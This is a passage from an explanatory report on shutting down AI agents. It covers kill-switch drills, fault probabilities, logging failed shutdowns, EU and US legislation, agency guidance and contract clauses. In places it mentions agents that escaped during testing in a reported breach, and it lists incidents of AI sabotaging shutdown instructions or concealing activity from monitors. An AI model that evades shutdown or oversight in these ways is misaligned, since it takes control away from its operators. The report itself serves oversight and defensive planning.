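3. They order a full stop of a test agent through the kill switch itself.
4. They break something on purpose, such as the link between the controller and the gateway, and order another stop.

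In the last stage, the drill succeeds only if the record shows a failure, the right person receives an alert and the second method works. Red Hat prefers unplugging a cable to disabling the network in software, because the software method does not accurately imitate a typical real failure. Companies should occasionally stop the real agent at a quiet time. Stopping a test agent does no harm, but using one for every drill would leave the real agent's permissions and map entries untested.

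Some checks can run automatically between drills. SUSE suggests having the cluster log in to each fencing device about every 30 minutes. A similar check of the network switch would have exposed the changed password within half an hour, but it would not show whether the switch can cut off the host.

If the company has two ways to isolate the agent, it should test them on different dates. Vatn shows that both are about 38% less likely to be broken at once if engineers test the second halfway between tests of the first. If each method develops one hidden fault every ten years and is tested yearly, the probability falls from 0.33% to 0.21%. These figures assume that the two methods fail independently. If a tenth of each method's faults come from a shared cause, such as one password for both, and staff test both on the same day, the shared faults alone leave both methods broken 0.5% of the time.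 Removing the shared password would help more than changing the dates.

Every real shutdown also tests the kill switch, if somebody records the result. If the finance department stops an agent in March and the isolation fails without anyone noticing, the fault will still be there in June. Recording the failure lets engineers repair it before then.

### Objections to keeping a record

Recording a failed shutdown does not stop the agent. Under the formula at the start of this section, the agent still keeps running in 5% of cases if staff notice every failure but have no second way to stop it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) raise a broader objection in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. They argue that a log may be evidence when someone has to answer for an action, but that it cannot replace the process that holds them to account.

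Shi and DiFranzo's review of 63 public papers and documents about agents suggests that many designers log what an agent does without providing a way to recover from its mistakes. Of the 63, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only two clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action. The sample isn't representative because they chose documents with rich technical detail, and companies may have recovery measures they don't publish, but the imbalance is still large. A shutdown record avoids this problem only if an entry showing a failed shutdown automatically starts the next method and pages a named person.

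False reports of failure are a more practical worry. Suppose the company stops 20 agents a year, one stop fails, and its checks wrongly report a failure after 5% of the successful stops. Staff would receive one real report and about one false report each year, which should not tire anyone. The problem grows if the controller sends a separate page for every target and every retry. It should retry for a few seconds before paging anyone, and send each person one alert covering all the targets they are responsible for. Shi and DiFranzo's advice on approval prompts, to focus people's attention on consequential actions that are hard to reverse, also applies to these alerts.

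A false report of a failed shutdown can also do damage if the next method is broad. Cutting off the first host because of a faulty check would needlessly interrupt two healthy agents. If a second, independent check takes only a few seconds, the controller should run it before using the broader method.

A false "stopped" would probably be harder to defend in a lawsuit than an honest "failed" followed by a second attempt four minutes later, and the duplicate payments would appear in the bank's records anyway. Lawyers may still object that a supplier or an investor could ask for the record and use it against the company, and "isolation failed, 10.00.15" is awkward to explain. Where a law requires logs, the company must keep some record. It can reduce the risk by having staff enter only what they observed and did, not guesses about blame.

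Employees may also resist keeping the record. Shi and DiFranzo cite earlier research in which record-keeping for accountability raised fears of surveillance and met resistance. An engineer who expects punishment for a line marked "failed" has a reason to write "succeeded" too soon. The company can limit these problems by using the names in the record to assign repairs and by giving each reader only the part they need. An auditor may need every line, but a supplier who received the same payment twice needs only the details of that payment and a contact.

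## What do laws and official guidance ask of a kill switch?

The company chose how to stop the invoice agent and what to record, but probably no AI law required it to do either. Most legal rules on stopping AI apply to systems used for sensitive decisions about people or to companies that develop the largest models, and an agent that pays suppliers fits neither description. Government cyber security agencies advise ordinary companies on stopping agents, but companies don't have to follow the advice.

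The rules still matter to the company because its model provider may have to obey some of them. The rules cover different parts of the problem. One calls for a stop button, another calls for a record of which program sent which order, and a third would have the government check that a shutdown happened.

### The EU AI Act's stop button

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. The high-risk uses it lists include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not paying invoices.

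Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The Act doesn't define "safe state", the most demanding part of that sentence. Read strictly, it would also require the stop to deal with half-finished work, such as an invoice the agent has paid but not yet marked as paid. Article 14 doesn't mention isolation or a map of what to stop.

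Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. They could supply part of a shutdown record, but the article doesn't specifically require a log of each stop order or evidence that the stop worked. The system produces these logs itself, which makes them weak evidence about its shutdown.

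Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. A vendor is therefore wrong to tell customers that Articles 12 and 14 already require them to have a kill switch, and most business agents are outside the scope of those articles anyway. Some customers will have to comply later, so a company buying software to screen job applicants should ask now how the software can be stopped.

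### A kill switch that traders already need

EU investment firms that trade by algorithm have needed a kill switch since January 2018. Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues it is connected to. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent.

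An unexecuted order is much like Friday's payment, and under the trading rule the firm deals with it by cancelling the order itself. Because the firm knows where each order came from, it can cancel a faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest alone. The invoice company could do the same if it attached the responsible agent's identifier to every queued job and payment.

The regulation also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, a more concrete version of the AI Act's safe state. Compliance staff must have direct contact at all times with whoever can use the kill function.

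Trading is an easier case than most agent work because a firm's orders go to a known set of venues, each with a standard way to cancel an order and report whether it has been executed. No standard message cancels an email to a supplier or restores a deleted file. Article 12 also does not cover isolating the computer that runs the algorithm, and its kill function does not undo completed trades. But it does show that regulators can require firms to identify which algorithm sent each order, as well as to have a kill switch, and that an industry can operate under those rules.

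### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers proof in the most detail. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at market cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That could include the invoice agent's model provider, but not the company that runs the agent.

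The Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

1. stop inference, the process by which a model produces its output;
2. terminate users' access;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
4. shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as throttling, disabling one capability or moving services to a backup, but it could decide against them. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* overstates the bill's text when it says companies would have to be able to reduce a system's computing power and disable individual capabilities.

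Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after a "covered incident". The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) and its operating data, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify this through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. The company's confirmation wouldn't be enough by itself, just as the finance department shouldn't rely on the container engine's report alone. The bill sets no deadline for the verification and doesn't define what evidence would be enough.

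Even a perfect audit at the model provider would leave much of the invoice company's problem unsolved. Stopping inference would not hold Friday's payment and would also stop the two healthy agents if they used the same model. The provider could still comply fully with the order, because the bill doesn't require anyone to trace which systems and queued jobs belong to a customer's agent.

The bill is fairly lenient towards companies whose switches have faults. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, but a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. The department would take voluntary disclosure into account when setting a penalty, and nonpublic information companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. These terms would give companies less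 reason to hide a failed shutdown. But 30 days is a long time to leave an emergency control broken, and as written, the exception could excuse a shutdown that failed during an actual emergency order.

Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. These include sabotage of or interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, loss of control, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A shutdown that failed because someone had changed a password probably wouldn't have to be reported, although it would reveal the same weakness in the switch.

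Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began in such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the question would remain open because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Since the bill was written in response to an escape, it should state clearly whether it covers escapes that begin during testing.

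The bill is some way from becoming law. In late October, PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* tracker listed twelve cosponsors, from both parties, and no recorded votes. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted it passed before the Congress ended in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

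### Other American proposals

In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), developers, not the government, would decide when to use it. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes the required mechanisms as slowing down or halting a laboratory's own agents. If that is accurate, a developer might comply by only slowing its agents down, which would let a hijacked agent keep working for its attacker.

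Kennedy asked for unanimous consent on 16 September, and Senator Rand Paul objected. One objection is enough to defeat such a request, so it failed without a vote on the bill. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. That is a fair concern about a broad mandate, and the House bill's thresholds for computing cost and revenue partly address it. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

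A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes closer to requiring a map. Two members of the House announced it on 9 September. It would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to discover and control agents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the institute's guidelines would tell organisations how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor their actions. The guidelines would help a company find an unregistered copy of its invoice agent, but not necessarily the jobs that copy had placed in a queue.

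The Frontier Act, introduced in the House in July, deals more with AI development than with shutting systems down. WLRN reports that it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

California has only asked for advice on a kill switch. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight that directs state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory switch for the most advanced models is feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The agencies must also consider whether AI companies should host independent auditors and report incidents in which they lose control of a system. Some headlines suggested that the state was now building a switch. For example, the full title of Governor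 of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) includes the phrase "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'".

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down fully and promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Any new state law could also conflict with the Frontier Act. As introduced, that bill would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for incident reporting and outside audits, both of which California is considering. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

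### Guidance for organisations that run agents

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice of 20 August is much closer to what the invoice company needs. *Cyber roundup*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, says the advice is for people who design and operate the environments in which agents work, in organisations of any size. The advice has no revenue or computing-power threshold that would exclude the company.

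The advice covers isolation as well as an immediate halt, and it lists network access separately from communication with the model's infrastructure. The distinction is useful because a firewall rule that blocks the internet may still let the agent reach a model on the company's own network.

The centre also recommends deciding, before deployment, how much autonomy a system needs. If the invoice agent, for example, can only prepare payments for a clerk to release, an operator has fewer payments to track down after a shutdown.

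The August advice is voluntary, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. A company that writes the advice into its contracts should therefore allow for later versions.

The joint guidance of May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies is also voluntary. It strongly recommends that organisations fit the risks of agents into their existing security model. This is good advice for shutdowns, because a company that can isolate an infected laptop at night already has people on call, an escalation list and someone with authority to interrupt work. It would still need to cover things specific to agents, such as derived credentials and queued jobs.

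### Who may order a stop

These instruments put the decision in different hands.

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Status in late November 2026 | Who decides on a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Law, but these duties apply only from December 2027 or August 2028 | The people assigned to oversee the system |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | In force | The firm |
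| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that offer the largest AI systems | In a House committee | The company, or the homeland security secretary after a covered incident |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers that sell advanced models in the US | Attempt to fast-track it failed in September | The developer |
| California's executive order | State agencies | Signed, but asks only for recommendations on a switch | Not settled |
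| UK and joint agency guidance | Organisations that build or run agents | Voluntary | The organisation |

Several companies may each control part of one agent. Suppose the invoice company bought the harness from a vendor. The company can isolate the container and hold Friday's payment, the vendor can disable its software, and the model provider can suspend the account. Any of them can interrupt the agent, but none can stop all its work on its own. They may also disagree if, for example, the vendor wants to disable every customer's copy because of a security flaw while the company is halfway through its month-end payments.

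The AI Act gives responsibilities for high-risk systems to both the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation using the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider. A provider that learns its system does not comply with the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Neither has to wait for the other to act, which is right in an emergency because the harm from pausing a system unnecessarily is usually easier to repair than the harm from failing to pause it.

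Financial market rules also give a switch to the side that receives the orders. A companion to the trading regulation requires venues to be able to cancel a firm's unexecuted orders if the firm asks, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the venue or a regulator has suspended the firm. A payment provider with a similar power could hold a second payment for invoice 1047 while the company was still looking for the agent.

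For an ordinary agent, contracts have to settle most of this. One proposal is contractual revocation, in which the other companies agree in advance that the agent's authority ends when they receive notice from a named person. Under general American principles of agency law, dismissing an employee does not by itself end the employee's apparent authority. A supplier who hasn't been told that a buyer was dismissed, and reasonably believes the buyer still works for the company, may be able to hold the company to the deal. These principles don't apply directly to an AI agent, which is not a legal person, but a payment provider that hasn't heard about a revocation is in much the same position as the supplier.

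A useful clause would do more than declare the authority at an end. For the invoice agent, it could require the payment provider to:

- accept an order to stop from either of two named people, at any hour, through a channel the agent cannot use;
- refuse new instructions from the agent within, say, one minute of notice;
- hold pending payments and list them, with the time at which it accepted each one;
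- extend the stop to credentials that the agent has passed to others;
- report what it could not stop.

The fourth item resembles the legal kill switch in *Law at the Speed of AI*. That proposal works across companies only if each one recognises the revocation and can trace the credentials. A sub-agent's host that never signed the contract has no obligation to the company under it.

The contract should also specify who pays for a mistaken stop, because a night-shift clerk who fears a claim for damages will hesitate to call for a stop. It should also cover payments that the provider sends after acknowledging the notice. The clause may entitle the company to compensation for these payments, but someone still has to recover the money.
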